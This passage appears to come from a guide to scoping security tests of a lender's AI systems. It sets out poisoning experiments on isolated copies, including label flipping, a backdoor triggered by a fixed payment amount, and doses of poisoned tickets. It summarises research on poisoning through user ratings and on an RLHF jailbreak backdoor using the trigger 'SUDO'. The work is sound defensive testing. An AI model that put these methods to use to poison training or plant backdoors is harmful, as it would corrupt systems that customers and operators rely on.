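| How fast can we restore the model? | "Quickly" | "Within two hours, the time it took in our last rehearsal" |
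| How will we prove removal? | "We will retrain" | "We will restore every record on the testers' list and compare the new model with one that was never poisoned" |

The lender should time a real restoration before it answers the third question. A copy of last week's weights is of little use if the payment software has changed and no longer accepts them.

To prove that an attack's effects have been removed, the lender needs to test for the specific harm, because a model can regain its overall accuracy and still be poisoned. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks, 58.5% and 58.3% for the largest size. For a backdoor, the lender could take 300 fraudulent payments that contain the trigger and check that the restored model catches as many as an unpoisoned one. Even a perfect result would only show that the backdoor probably affects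 fewer than about 1% of such payments.

If the lender can't answer one of the four questions for a live model, it can still allow the attack on a copy.

### Five levels of permission

A client can choose among five levels of permission, from reading documents to poisoning a live model. These levels are specific to this report and are not an industry standard.

| Permission | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Cost | Danger |
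|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of documents and controls | Which controls should exist, and who can change the training data | Whether the controls work | A few days of interviews and reading | Very little |
| Marker records that stop before training | Whether a record from a given source can reach the training set | Whether poison would pass the same checks or change the model | Several days, including work on a filter | Low, unless the filter fails |
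| Poisoning an isolated copy | How much a given dose changes the model | Whether an attacker could deliver that dose unnoticed | Dozens of training runs and a secure copy of the data | A leak of the copied data, or the accidental release of a poisoned model |
| Poisoning a staging pipeline with production's checks | Whether those checks stop the poison or the poisoned model | Whether production and its staff would respond in the same way | A realistic duplicate of the pipeline | Moderate, because staging may share passwords or storage with production |
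| Poisoning live training | Whether this attack works under real conditions | Whether other attacks would work | Constant monitoring and a rehearsed recovery | Real customers may lose money or service |

A review should start with how the data moves and who can change it. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends tracking where data came from and how it changed, vetting data suppliers and limiting the model's exposure to unverified sources. OWASP also recommends storing checksums for data and approved weights. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. At the lender, a reviewer might ask whether anybody would notice if one analyst began to label far fewer payments as fraud than their colleagues do. If nobody compares the analysts' labels, the reviewer has found a weakness without having to poison any data.

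Testers can use marker records to test part of the route. For example, they could send 20 small payments between the lender's own test accounts, each with an agreed reference. A filter would remove the payments just before training, and an engineer would confirm that none remained in the final training set. The filter has to work the first time, so the engineers should try it on invented data beforehand.

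Testing on an isolated copy measures what happens after the poison arrives. Combining that result with the marker-record result doesn't show that the whole attack would work, because marker records are harmless and a check that lets them through might still catch poisoned ones. Testers can find out whether poisoned records get through by using a staging pipeline, a rehearsal version of the live system, if it has the same checks as production.

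Staging could be especially informative for label flipping. Many checks look for unusual records, but a payment whose label an analyst has flipped is a real payment with ordinary-looking fields, so a check that ignores the label would find nothing unusual. The lender would need a check that compares the label with a second analyst's opinion or an independent model's prediction. OWASP warns that filters can also discard rare but valid records. Fraud is rare at the lender, so an overly strict filter could help the attacker by discarding real fraud records.

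A filter may also fail against poison that doesn't look suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that none of the data-level defences it tested reduced the attack's success to the level seen in models trained on clean data.

### Should the client exclude these attacks?

There are good reasons to exclude training-time attacks. They take time and specialist skill, and the harm can outlast a 21-day test. A sceptical client might add that experiments have already shown that poisoning works, so another one would reveal little. The client could instead spend the money on controlling access to the training data, on the assumption that anyone who can change it can damage the model.

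This is sound advice for a client with weak access controls. If all 25 analysts share one password, the lender should fix that before it pays anyone to train dozens of poisoned models. A client that only uses a hosted model and never fine-tunes it can also leave these attacks out.

For System A, however, a complete ban would leave a realistic attack untested. The analysts need to change labels to do their jobs, so the lender can't remove their access. It can only choose how many of their decisions to check, which depends on how much damage one dishonest analyst could do. The lender can't estimate that damage for its own payments from published experiments on language models and handwritten digits. A final report that omitted poisoning might also lead managers to think System A had passed every important test, when the testers had only attacked it from the outside.

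Most of the objections concern poisoning a live model. An isolated copy avoids the danger to customers, and a classifier is usually cheap enough to train many times. The lender should therefore allow poisoning on an isolated copy of System A and use the result to decide whether the more expensive staging test is worthwhile.

### A worked test on a copy of System A

The lender's engineers copy the training code and data to an account that isn't connected to the model registry or the payment software. They remove customers' names and run the training themselves. The testers tell the engineers how to choose which labels to change, so the testers don't need to see all 900,000 records.

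The training data covers a 90-day period that ended four weeks ago. The engineers test each model on the payments made since then. At the lender's usual rate, that is 280,000 payments, including about 1,400 frauds. Nobody changes the labels in this test set.

Suppose the testers change 450 labels from fraud to genuine in training data that contains 4,500 frauds. This alters 10% of the fraud class but only 0.05% of all records, so a monitoring system that raises an alarm when 0.1% of records change would miss it. The model would have fewer fraud examples to learn from, and the 450 relabelled records would contradict those that remain.

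The number of labels is also evidence about the attacker. If the 25 analysts share the work equally, each labels about 180 frauds in 90 days.

| Labels changed | Share of all records | Share of the fraud class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | Nobody: this is the control |
| 45 | 0.005% | 1% | One analyst who hides a quarter of the frauds they see |
| 180 | 0.02% | 4% | One analyst who hides every fraud they see |
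| 450 | 0.05% | 10% | Three analysts working together, or someone who can write to the data warehouse |

The testers should try each dose in two sets of runs. In the first, they choose frauds at random. In the second, they choose frauds of only one kind, since a real attacker would probably want to protect a particular method of theft. If 600 of the 4,500 frauds involved gift cards, for example, changing 450 of their labels would mark 75% of gift-card fraud as genuine, although the dose would still be 10% of the fraud class.

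As a control, the engineers also train several models on the original labels, with the same code and settings. Without this control, the testers couldn't tell whether the poison had caused a missed fraud or System A would have missed it anyway.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so two models trained on identical data may differ. The engineers should therefore train ten models for each condition, using the same ten random seeds (the numbers that determine those choices) for every condition. For each seed, the testers should choose a new set of labels to change, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection. The control and six poisoned conditions make 70 runs, which would take a little over 23 hours at 20 minutes each.

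Ten repetitions is a compromise. *Phantom Transfer* compares 32 poisoned runs, which have an average success rate of 51%, with 32 matched clean runs, which average 0.25%. The paper describes repeating every condition five times as too expensive. The lender can afford more repetition because its classifier is much smaller, and it needs more because the difference between its poisoned and clean runs may be far less obvious.

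**Measure of harm.** The share of frauds that a model misses when it flags a fixed number of payments is a better measure than overall accuracy. A model that called every payment genuine would be right 99.5% of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the wider point that weaknesses can persist while ordinary performance figures look strong. Here, each model flags the 2,800 payments with the highest scores, or 1% of the test set. If the number were not fixed, a poisoned model could appear to catch more fraud by stopping more genuine customers.

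Before the first run, the lender decides what would count as serious harm. It might choose an average rise of five percentage points in the share of fraud missed, if that rise is clearly larger than the normal variation between control models. Five points would mean about 70 more missed frauds in four weeks. The testers should report the same measure separately for gift-card fraud, which accounts for about 187 cases in the test set.

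Suppose the control models miss 20% of fraud on average, with individual runs between 18% and 22%. If the testers change 450 labels at random and the average becomes 21%, they have found no clear harm. If they change only gift-card labels, the models might miss 65% of gift-card fraud instead of 20%. The overall miss rate would rise only about six points, to 26%, so a manager who saw only that figure could overlook how well the attack had worked. One run of each model isn't enough, because a single control at 18% and a single poisoned model at 22% would suggest a four-point effect that might be due to chance.

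For ten more runs, the engineers plant a backdoor. They choose 180 frauds, change the amount of each to £613.37, which serves as the trigger, and label them as genuine. The poisoned and control models then score 300 frauds from the test set twice, once with the original amounts and once with the trigger. A payment counts as a success for the attacker only if the poisoned model passes it with the trigger and catches it without the trigger, and the matching control model catches both versions. Otherwise, the testers might attribute to the backdoor an effect that comes from the amount alone.

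The testers can use the gift-card attack to see how well the lender would recover from a real one. They reveal a random half of the 450 changed labels, as if investigators had found only those. The engineers then correct these labels and retrain ten times. If the models still miss much more gift-card fraud than the control, the lender knows that a partial clean-up would not be enough.

By the end, the engineers have trained 80 poisoned or partly repaired models and ten controls. None of these models may enter the registry, and the engineers delete them after the testers have checked the results. The engineers also compare the checksums of the live weights with those recorded before the test, allowing for any scheduled weekly updates, to confirm that nobody has released a poisoned model.

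### What the lender permits

The same approach works for System C, but the testers should set the doses by number of examples, because the fine-tuning experiments suggest that the number matters more than their share of the data. The testers could add 0, 50, 100 or 250 poisoned tickets to the 20,000 to teach the copy something harmless, such as ending its draft with an odd phrase when a trigger appears. They would then test it on 300 new tickets with the trigger, 300 with a phrase similar to the trigger and 300 with neither. The lender may be able to afford only three runs per dose, so the testers should report each run's result separately.

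The lender can now replace the pending entries in its table.

| Asset | Write permission |
|---|---|
| System A's weights | No direct changes; the engineers may train poisoned versions on the isolated copy |
| System C's weights | No direct changes; the engineers may train poisoned versions on the isolated copy |
| System A's training data | Up to 450 labels per run, on the isolated copy |
| System C's fine-tuning data | Up to 250 added tickets per run, on the isolated copy |
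| Labelling tool | On the copy with invented payments only |

The lender forbids direct changes to weights because the result would be predictable. Someone who can replace a saved model can make it do almost anything. The useful test is whether an intruder can reach the registry, which the testers already have permission to try.

The lender also lets the testers move to staging if changing 180 or fewer labels causes serious harm on the copy, because one analyst could carry out that attack alone. The testers may then repeat the attack with the same number of changes in a staging pipeline that has production's checks. If it takes 450 changed labels to cause serious harm, the lender may decide to tighten access to the data warehouse first and leave the staging test for another year.

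## Deciding whether production retraining and feedback loops are in scope

The lender has forbidden its testers to poison a live model, but Systems A and C will keep learning from live data while the test runs. System A will retrain three times in the 21 days. The lender therefore has to decide whether the testers may attack through this retraining and, if not, how to keep data from their ordinary testing out of it.

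OWASP AI Exchange notes that training data usually exists only in the development environment. A model that trains continuously on data from live use is an exception, because some of its training data is in the live system and needs protection there too. At the lender, anyone who can send a payment can add a record to System A's training data.

### Tracing the routes from use to training

The lender can start with a customer or employee action, such as rating a reply, and follow the resulting record until it reaches a training file or goes no further. For each route, the lender asks what data the system collects, who filters it, when training runs and what check a new model must pass before release.

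| Route | What the system collects | Who filters it | When training runs | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst labels (A) | Each payment and its label | A program removes duplicates, but nobody reviews the labels | Every week | Share of fraud caught in the evaluation set |
| Customer ratings (C) | "Helpful" or "not helpful" for each reply | The monthly export keeps only tickets rated helpful | Every 30 days | 500 test questions |
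| Corrected outputs (C) | The reply that staff sent, including their edits to the draft | The same export | Every 30 days | The same 500 questions |
| Clicks (B) | Which links customers open | Nobody | Never, at present | None |
| Stored conversations (B) | Questions, retrieved passages and answers | The provider, if it keeps them | Unknown until the provider answers | Unknown |

The lender should ask System B's provider whether it trains on customers' conversations from the type of account that the testers will use, since one company's products may have different terms. Clicks are harmless for now, but if the engineers later use them to train the program that ranks search results, someone could influence the ranking by opening the same link hundreds of times.

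System A's own scores can also affect its training labels, though this route is less obvious. The system receives about 10,000 payments a day, so analysts can't study each one. Suppose they examine the payments with high scores and label the rest as genuine in bulk unless a customer complains. If System A misses a fraud and nobody complains, the payment becomes a training example of a genuine payment. Next week's model may then be more likely to miss similar frauds, a feedback loop that can occur without an attacker.

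Routes can also run from one system to another. A customer might paste one of System B's answers into a ticket, and a staff member might repeat it in the reply. If the customer rates the reply as helpful, System C will train on text from System B's vector store. A planted help page would then change System C's weights, even though planting it was a deployment-time attack.

### Retraining, memory and vector-store updates

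Staff may say that a system "learns" from users when it only stores their text. The lender should find out whether the system retrains on that text or only stores it, because each needs a different clean-up.

| Process | What changes | When the effect begins | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's weights | When the new model goes live | Deploy an earlier version and remove the records from the training data |
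| Agent memory | Text that the agent saves and reads again | In the next session that reads it | Delete the saved text |
| Vector-store update | Passages that the search can return | After the next indexing run | Delete the passage and any copies |

The term "runtime model poisoning" can add to the confusion. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has a test with this name, separate from its tests for poisoned training sets and fine-tuning poisoning. OWASP's *4. 実行時のアプリケーションのセキュリティ脅威*, a Japanese translation project's copy of the AI Exchange's chapter on runtime threats, defines the term as altering the model's parameters inside the live system, or tampering with the software that handles the model's inputs and outputs.

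Under that definition, an intruder who overwrites System C's weights on the server has carried out runtime model poisoning, but a customer who gives misleading ratings hasn't, because the weights change only at the next scheduled training run. Clients could easily assume that the test also covers feedback, so they should ask what the testers would do. The lender can leave out any part of the test that overwrites weights, because it has already forbidden direct changes to them.

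### How ordinary test traffic gets into training

An evasion test can contaminate a model even if the testers aren't trying to poison it. In the black-box search planned for System A, testers send up to 1,000 fraud-like payments designed to look genuine to the model. If the payments pass and analysts label them as genuine in bulk, up to 1,000 wrong labels will enter the live model's next training set. That is more than twice the 450 labels the lender allowed testers to change per run, and it allowed those changes only on an isolated copy.

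If the analysts instead marked all 1,000 payments as fraud, the fraud class would grow from 4,500 records to 5,500, and the testers' invented payments would make up 18% of it. System A might then start stopping similar payments from real customers.

Retraining on the testers' payments would distort the test. Suppose an attack works on day 3 and fails on day 6, after the weekly retraining. The testers might conclude that the attack was never reliable, when in fact the model had learned from their payments.

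System C is less exposed because the testers can send most of their 2,990 planned prompts directly to the model, without creating tickets. But they also need to see what staff receive. Suppose they submit 300 attacks as real tickets and rate every reply as helpful to close the conversation. The export could then include all 300, more than the 250 poisoned tickets the lender allows on a copy.

A ban on data poisoning doesn't cover these accidents, so the lender needs a rule about where test records may go, whatever the reason for creating them.

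### Keeping test records out

The lender can tag the testers' accounts, filter out their records, pause retraining or save an earlier model. Each safeguard can fail unnoticed, but a marker record can expose the failure.

| Safeguard | How it can fail | What a marker record would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged accounts | The payment software stores the tag but doesn't copy it to the data warehouse | The marker is in the warehouse without its tag |
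| Exclusion filter | The filter covers the weekly program but not an engineer's separate copy of the data | The marker is missing from one training file and present in another |
| Paused retraining | Training stops but collection continues, so the test records wait for the next run | The marker appears in the first training file after the pause |
| Saved model version | The lender restores the old weights but leaves the test records in the data | The marker appears in the next training file after the restoration |

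An engineer should look for each marker in both the data warehouse and the final training file. If a marker reaches the warehouse but not the training file, the filter probably worked. If it appears in neither, the engineer can't tell whether the filter works, because the marker may have been lost before reaching it.

The testers should send a few markers by each route they plan to use, such as the mobile app, the website and a scheduled payment, because 20 sent by the same route would prove little more than one. They should also send one or two from an account that the engineers have deliberately left untagged. If those reach the last step before training, where an engineer removes them by reference number, the lender will know that the tag is its only protection.

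Removing a record doesn't always remove its influence. A fraud model may use totals, such as the number of payments a shop received in the past day. If a program calculates those totals before the filter runs, a test payment can still affect the totals attached to other customers' records after the filter deletes the payment. The testers should therefore pay only accounts that no real customer uses. The engineers can compare a total with and without the marker.

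The model's release check can fail in a similar way. If the model-risk team refreshes the evaluation set with recent payments, test records may enter that set too. A contaminated model could then score well because it has learned the same mistakes the evaluation set contains.

A saved version helps only if it predates the first test record. For System A, that means a version from before day 1, because the day 12 version may already have learned from the first week's tests.

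### Attacks through user ratings

An attacker could also use these routes on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. The attacker couldn't write the replies, so they had to get the model to produce a false statement before they could rate it.

In their method, the attacker told the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false statement for the other. The attacker then rated the false statement positively and the true one negatively. The method works best when the model produces each about half the time. If it never produces the false statement, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, training has little left to change. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, which suggests that a strong model will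 follow the instruction. However, the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

The researchers trained a smaller open-weight model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on 2,000 rated records. The attacker created 200 of these, and the rest were ordinary feedback from a public dataset. One attack promoted an invented animal called a wag. After training, they asked the model about wags without mentioning a coin and made it choose between a true and a false answer.

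| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure choice before the attack | After the attack | Result when the model wrote its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts included the question | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 |
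| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

A model guessing between two answers would be wrong about half the time, so the 51% result shows that the attack removed the model's tendency to choose the true answer, but not that it made the model consistently choose the false one. Performance on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check might have missed the attack.

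Adding ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned records and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The open-ended results are much weaker and more relevant to System C, which writes its own replies. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. The attack had a smaller effect under another training method, with reported rates of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main results, but judging by these rates, the training method seems to matter a great deal. They did not test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

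Insecure code was the exception in open-ended answers, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it. A realistic attack on System C might therefore reward something it already does occasionally, such as offering to waive a fee, instead of trying to teach it an invented fact. Staff edit each draft before sending it, so the attacker would also have to get the change past them. The lender should measure how many drafts staff send unchanged, because if they don't read a draft, System C has no more protection than the system in the experiment had.

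### Earlier evidence from human feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an attack by one of the people AI developers pay to rate replies. They altered a public dataset from Anthropic by adding the trigger word "SUDO" to some harmful requests and reversing the ratings, so that the harmful reply became the preferred one.

In this type of training, developers first train a reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. On ordinary requests, the reward model remained accurate even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

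The attack was much harder to carry through to the finished language model. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker cannot rate the replies in the second step, because the reward model does that. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker needed to poison about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations. A smaller share was enough if the attacker chose one harmful topic or if training made more passes over the data.

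Hillel and colleagues trained their model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. That may be one reason 200 records had a visible effect, although the two attacks had different goals and the researchers measured success differently. A client should ask how its system uses ratings in training, as well as how many it collects.

### What happened to Tay

People often use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of poisoning through feedback. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist messages. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

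It isn't clear that the users changed what Tay had learned. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but it did not disclose the exact flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Users reportedly produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, while other replies were Tay's own. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

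If Tay was only repeating what users typed, this was a deployment-time attack that didn't involve retraining. The replies that users hadn't dictated might have come from learning during the conversations or from Tay's original training data. Tay is therefore weak evidence about poisoning, but it shows how quickly an attack can spread through a public system. A client whose model updates continuously would have much less time to respond than the lender, which has a week between System A's updates.

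### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose the lender also has customers in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the EU AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

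Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components. Neither paragraph requires a penetration test.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. A system in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The lender's lawyers would need to decide whether a change to the retraining process counts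 as a significant design change.

Article 15 may never apply to the lender's three systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats credit scoring as high-risk, but not customer support that only helps people before or after a credit decision. The law firm William Fry's *high risk ai in financial services* says a system is not high-risk if its main purpose is fraud detection. But the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a narrower exception, for systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud. The lender should take legal advice before relying on the exception, especially if it starts using System A's scores to decide who gets a loan.

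Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions, which they read as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. The wording also leaves gaps that matter to the lender. A dishonest analyst is authorised to use the labelling tool, so may not count as an "unauthorised third party", and the testers would not count either. A client that complied with Article 15 would still have to decide how to handle its own test traffic.

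### How long the effects could last

System C retrains every 30 days, so a 21-day test may not include a training run. If the lender chose the start date at random, the test would have a 70% chance (21 ÷ 30) of including one.

The chance of learning anything useful from that run is lower. Suppose the testers need five days before it to submit tickets and collect ratings, and three days after it to examine the new model. The run would then have to fall within a 13-day part of the test, which would happen only 43% of the time. But the lender knows the date of the next run, so it can choose a start date that places the run within those 13 days.

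System A has the opposite problem, because test payments can keep affecting training after the test ends. Each weekly run uses the last 90 days of payments, so a single record can affect 12 or 13 runs. If a tester makes a payment on day 1, three of those runs take place during the test and nine or ten after it. A payment made on day 21 stays in the window until day 111. Unless the engineers delete it, somebody at the lender has to keep it out of every training file until then.

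### What a small drop in fraud detection would cost

The lender can judge whether a live attack is worth the risk by estimating the cost of a small loss of accuracy. Suppose System A catches 90% of fraud in production, where it can flag more payments than in the test on the isolated copy. The lender sees 350 frauds a week and loses £400 on each one the system misses.

If poisoned or accidental test records reduced detection to 88%, System A would miss seven more frauds a week. That would cost £2,800 a week, or £36,400 over 13 weeks if the effect stayed the same and nobody noticed it.

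The lender might well fail to notice. If each fraud had an independent 90% chance of being caught, the weekly total would average 315, with a standard deviation of about 5.6, so a drop of seven could easily look like normal variation. The total shortfall would take about three weeks to exceed two standard deviations, and by then the lender would have lost £8,400. Late fraud reports could delay discovery further.

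The lender has said that it will accept no loss of customers' money and will spend up to £5,000 on computing and staff time. Any loss to customers from the first seven missed frauds would break the limit on customer losses. If the lender repaid the customers, it would still lose more than £5,000 by the end of the second week.

### Choosing between a live, paused or parallel pipeline

During the test, the lender can let the testers attack the live retraining pipeline, pause retraining, or run a parallel pipeline. A parallel pipeline receives a daily copy of production data and trains on the same schedule, but the lender doesn't use its models to make decisions about real payments or replies.

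| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | Whether the real checks and staff stop the attack | A small effect, unless the test runs for long enough | £2,800 a week if detection falls by two points |
| Paused pipeline | Whether attacks work on one fixed version of the model | Anything about retraining | Fraud that an up-to-date model would have caught |
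| Parallel pipeline | How test records change later models | How staff would respond to a live failure | Extra computing, secure storage and engineers' time |

The argument for a live test is that a copy can't reproduce the whole system. In a parallel pipeline, the live model still decides which payments the analysts examine, so poisoning the copy has no effect on the labels it will later learn from. The engineers can simulate that effect by labelling a payment as genuine if the copied model would have let it pass and no customer complained, but they would be guessing what the analysts would have done.

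However, a live test would be a poor way to measure a two-point drop, because 21 days is barely long enough to tell it from normal variation. The parallel pipeline can measure the drop more clearly and at less risk. The engineers can score the same 350 frauds with a clean model and a contaminated one, then list the frauds that only one of them catches. Since both models score the same payments, a good or bad week affects them equally.

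Pausing the updates also costs money. Suppose System A loses half a percentage point of detection for each weekly update it misses. If the lender skips the updates on days 5, 12 and 19, detection will be half a point worse in the first week after day 5, one point worse in the second and one and a half points worse in the third. At £1,400 per point per week, the pause would cost £4,200. The lender can measure the actual loss by running a three-week-old model on current payments.

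### The lender's decision for System A

The lender excludes System A's production retraining from attack but keeps it running. Fraud changes too quickly for the lender to pause all updates for three weeks without good reason. The testers may use tagged accounts for their searches, and an exclusion filter must remove those accounts' payments before training.

The testers first send 20 marker payments, spread across the routes they intend to use, and start the main test only after an engineer confirms that the filter works. The engineer then searches for test records before every weekly retraining run. If any got through, the engineer stops that run and leaves the current model in place until the team fixes the filter. A delay of a day or two does much less harm than a three-week pause.

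The testers may try poisoned labels in a parallel pipeline only if this isolated copy meets the condition already set for staging, which is that changing 180 or fewer labels causes serious harm. Instead of building another system, the lender can connect its staging pipeline to a daily copy of production data.

### The lender's decision for System C

For System C, the lender schedules the test between two training runs. If the model trains on the day before the test starts, the testers finish nine days before the next run. That gives the engineers time to delete the test tickets and inspect the monthly export. The lender loses nothing by pausing retraining, because no run was due during those 21 days.

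The testers can still study feedback by asking the engineers for extra training runs on the isolated copy. In the earlier plan for System C, they could write the poisoned replies themselves. They should add a separate condition in which they act only as customers, so the replies must be drafts the model produced. If this attack fails but the one using replies written by the testers works, the lender should worry more about dishonest staff than about customers' ratings.

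They may also submit 20 marker tickets about the invented savings account to the live system and rate the replies as helpful. Staff who answer the tickets shouldn't know which ones are markers, or they may edit those drafts more carefully than usual. An engineer then checks whether the export includes the tickets and removes them before the next run.

| Day | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Engineers save the current model and check the markers | Scheduled training run takes place on day 0 |
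| 1–21 | Retraining continues on days 5, 12 and 19, after a search for test records | No production training |
| 22–29 | Engineers delete test payments and recalculate affected totals | Engineers delete test tickets and inspect the export |
| 30 | Weekly searches continue | Next production run takes place if the export is clean |
| 111 | The last test payment would leave the 90-day window | No further action unless an old copy of the tickets turns up |

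The lender should name the engineer responsible for the searches through day 111, because the testers' contract will have ended long before then. If that engineer finds a test record in a later training file, they should have authority to stop the training run without waiting for the testing firm.

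## Writing the scope and judging the finished test against it

The engineer's authority to stop a training run on day 100 is useful only if it is in writing, because the manager who agreed to it may have changed jobs by then. The scope document should therefore make sense to someone who attended none of the meetings. Readers can also check the final report against it.

### Objectives that a test can disprove

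The scope document should begin by stating what each system must keep doing while under attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this an operational objective, and they reject wording such as "the assistant should be trustworthy" as too general to test. An objective can be an absolute rule or a threshold. Before testing starts, the client describes the behaviour that would violate each objective.

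| System | Objective | Behaviour that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A fraudster must not be able to disguise a stolen-card payment that System A would otherwise stop | A feasible payment passes after System A has stopped an undisguised version of it |
| B | An attacker must not be able to give customers false rates or fees, or obtain staff procedures | An answer contains the attacker's figure, or a search from a customer's account returns a staff passage |
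| C | Customers must not receive another customer's details, or a fee waiver that no manager approved | Staff send a reply that contains either |

System A misses some fraud even when no one is attacking it, so its test objective covers only fraudulent payments that it would otherwise have caught. The rule on staff procedures allows no exceptions, so returning a single passage violates it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the authorisation to list the behaviours testers may challenge and the means they may use, as well as the machines they may attack. For example, it should specify whether testers may create fake tickets or change retrieved documents. If the lender listed only servers and accounts, its testers might have permission to break into the vector store's host but not to plant a help page.

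### Stop conditions and restoration

A stop condition should be an event that somebody will notice in time to act. The lender chooses events that an engineer or tester can see within hours, rather than a fall in fraud detection, because a small drop could go unnoticed until the test was over.

| Event | What stops | When it can restart |
|---|---|---|
| A test record reaches a training file | That training run | After an engineer fixes the filter and it catches a new marker record |
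| A real customer's details appear in a result | That attack | When the data-protection officer agrees |
| A real customer receives text from a planted page | All tests that use planted pages | After an engineer removes the pages and finds out why the customer saw one |
| A testing machine reaches an address outside the agreed list | All automated attacks | After somebody tries the connection again and it fails |
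| The provider withdraws or questions its permission | All attacks on System B's model | When the provider confirms its permission in writing |
| A poisoned model leaves the isolated account, or an unknown intruder appears | The whole test | When the lender's head of security agrees |

Any of the named contacts can stop the test by phone, without first proving that the testers caused the problem. The testers then send nothing more, but they leave their records in place until an engineer has listed them, because a hasty clean-up could destroy evidence of what went wrong. Planted pages are an exception because customers may still be reading them, so an engineer saves a copy of each and removes the original at once.

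If the live version of System A goes wrong, the engineers deploy the version they saved before day 1. Deploying it took two hours in rehearsal. Most restoration work is more routine and starts when the test ends.

| What the test leaves behind | How to remove it | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 help pages | Editors delete them, and engineers clear the index and saved search results | Searches that used to find the pages no longer return them |
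| Test payments | Engineers delete them and recalculate affected totals | A search of every System A training file until day 111 |
| Test tickets | Engineers delete them from the file store and monthly export | A search of System C's next training file |
| Poisoned models on isolated copies | Engineers delete them after the testers check the results | The registry contains only models from scheduled training runs |
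| Weights, embeddings and records that the testers hold | The testers delete them | A signed list of every copy, including backups |
| Test accounts and keys | The lender closes them | An attempt to log in with each one fails |

The engineers should run each search and save the results before they delete anything. If a search found all 50 pages on day 21 and none on day 22, the clean-up probably worked. If they first ran the search on day 22 and found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the pages were gone or the search was faulty.

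The testers' own copies of System A's weights are easy to forget, but a thief could use one even if the lender had cleaned its own systems perfectly.

### The lender's completed scope

The scope fits on one page. The lender attaches the asset table, the three tables above, the testers' instructions and the signed permissions.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether an attacker can violate the objectives for Systems A, B and C |
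| Attackers | A fraudster with ordinary accounts; a hostile customer; someone with an editor's account; a dishonest analyst or support worker, on copies only; an intruder who tries to reach the model registry |
| Dates | Days 1–21, between System C's training runs on days 0 and 30 |
| Included assets | Systems A and C; System B's web page, prompts, filters and retrieval; help pages; model registry; copies of the vector store and labelling tool |
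| Excluded assets | The provider's weights and servers; the partner's file feed; evaluation sets; logs of other people's sessions; production retraining |
| Deployment-time attacks | A: white-box search on a copy, then replay from customer accounts. B: direct and indirect prompt injection, and searches across access groups. C: injection through tickets, and memorisation tests |
| Training-time attacks | Isolated copies only, with up to 450 changed labels per run for A and 250 added tickets per run for C. Staging for A only if 180 or fewer changes cause serious harm |
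| Forbidden everywhere | Denial-of-service attacks; attempts to identify people in the payment records |
| Test records allowed in production | 50 marked help pages; 20 marker payments; 20 marker tickets; 300 attack tickets, which testers leave unrated; other payments from tagged accounts |
| Attempts | A: up to 1,000 payments per black-box search. B and C: ten attacks each, with 299 runs per attack |
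| Minimum coverage | Replay of the best payments from A; all 36 combinations of user and access group for B; at least five of the ten attacks on B and on C |
| Versions | Testers record the model version, prompt version and settings for every attempt. System A changes on days 5, 12 and 19 |
| Acceptable loss | No customers' money; up to £5,000 for computing and staff time |
| Contacts | Lender's test manager, on-call engineer, head of security and data-protection officer; testing firm's lead; provider's security desk |
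| Restoration | Live models within two hours; searches for test payments until day 111 |
| Authority | Each asset's owner signs. The provider's permission names the testing firm, accounts, dates and attacks |

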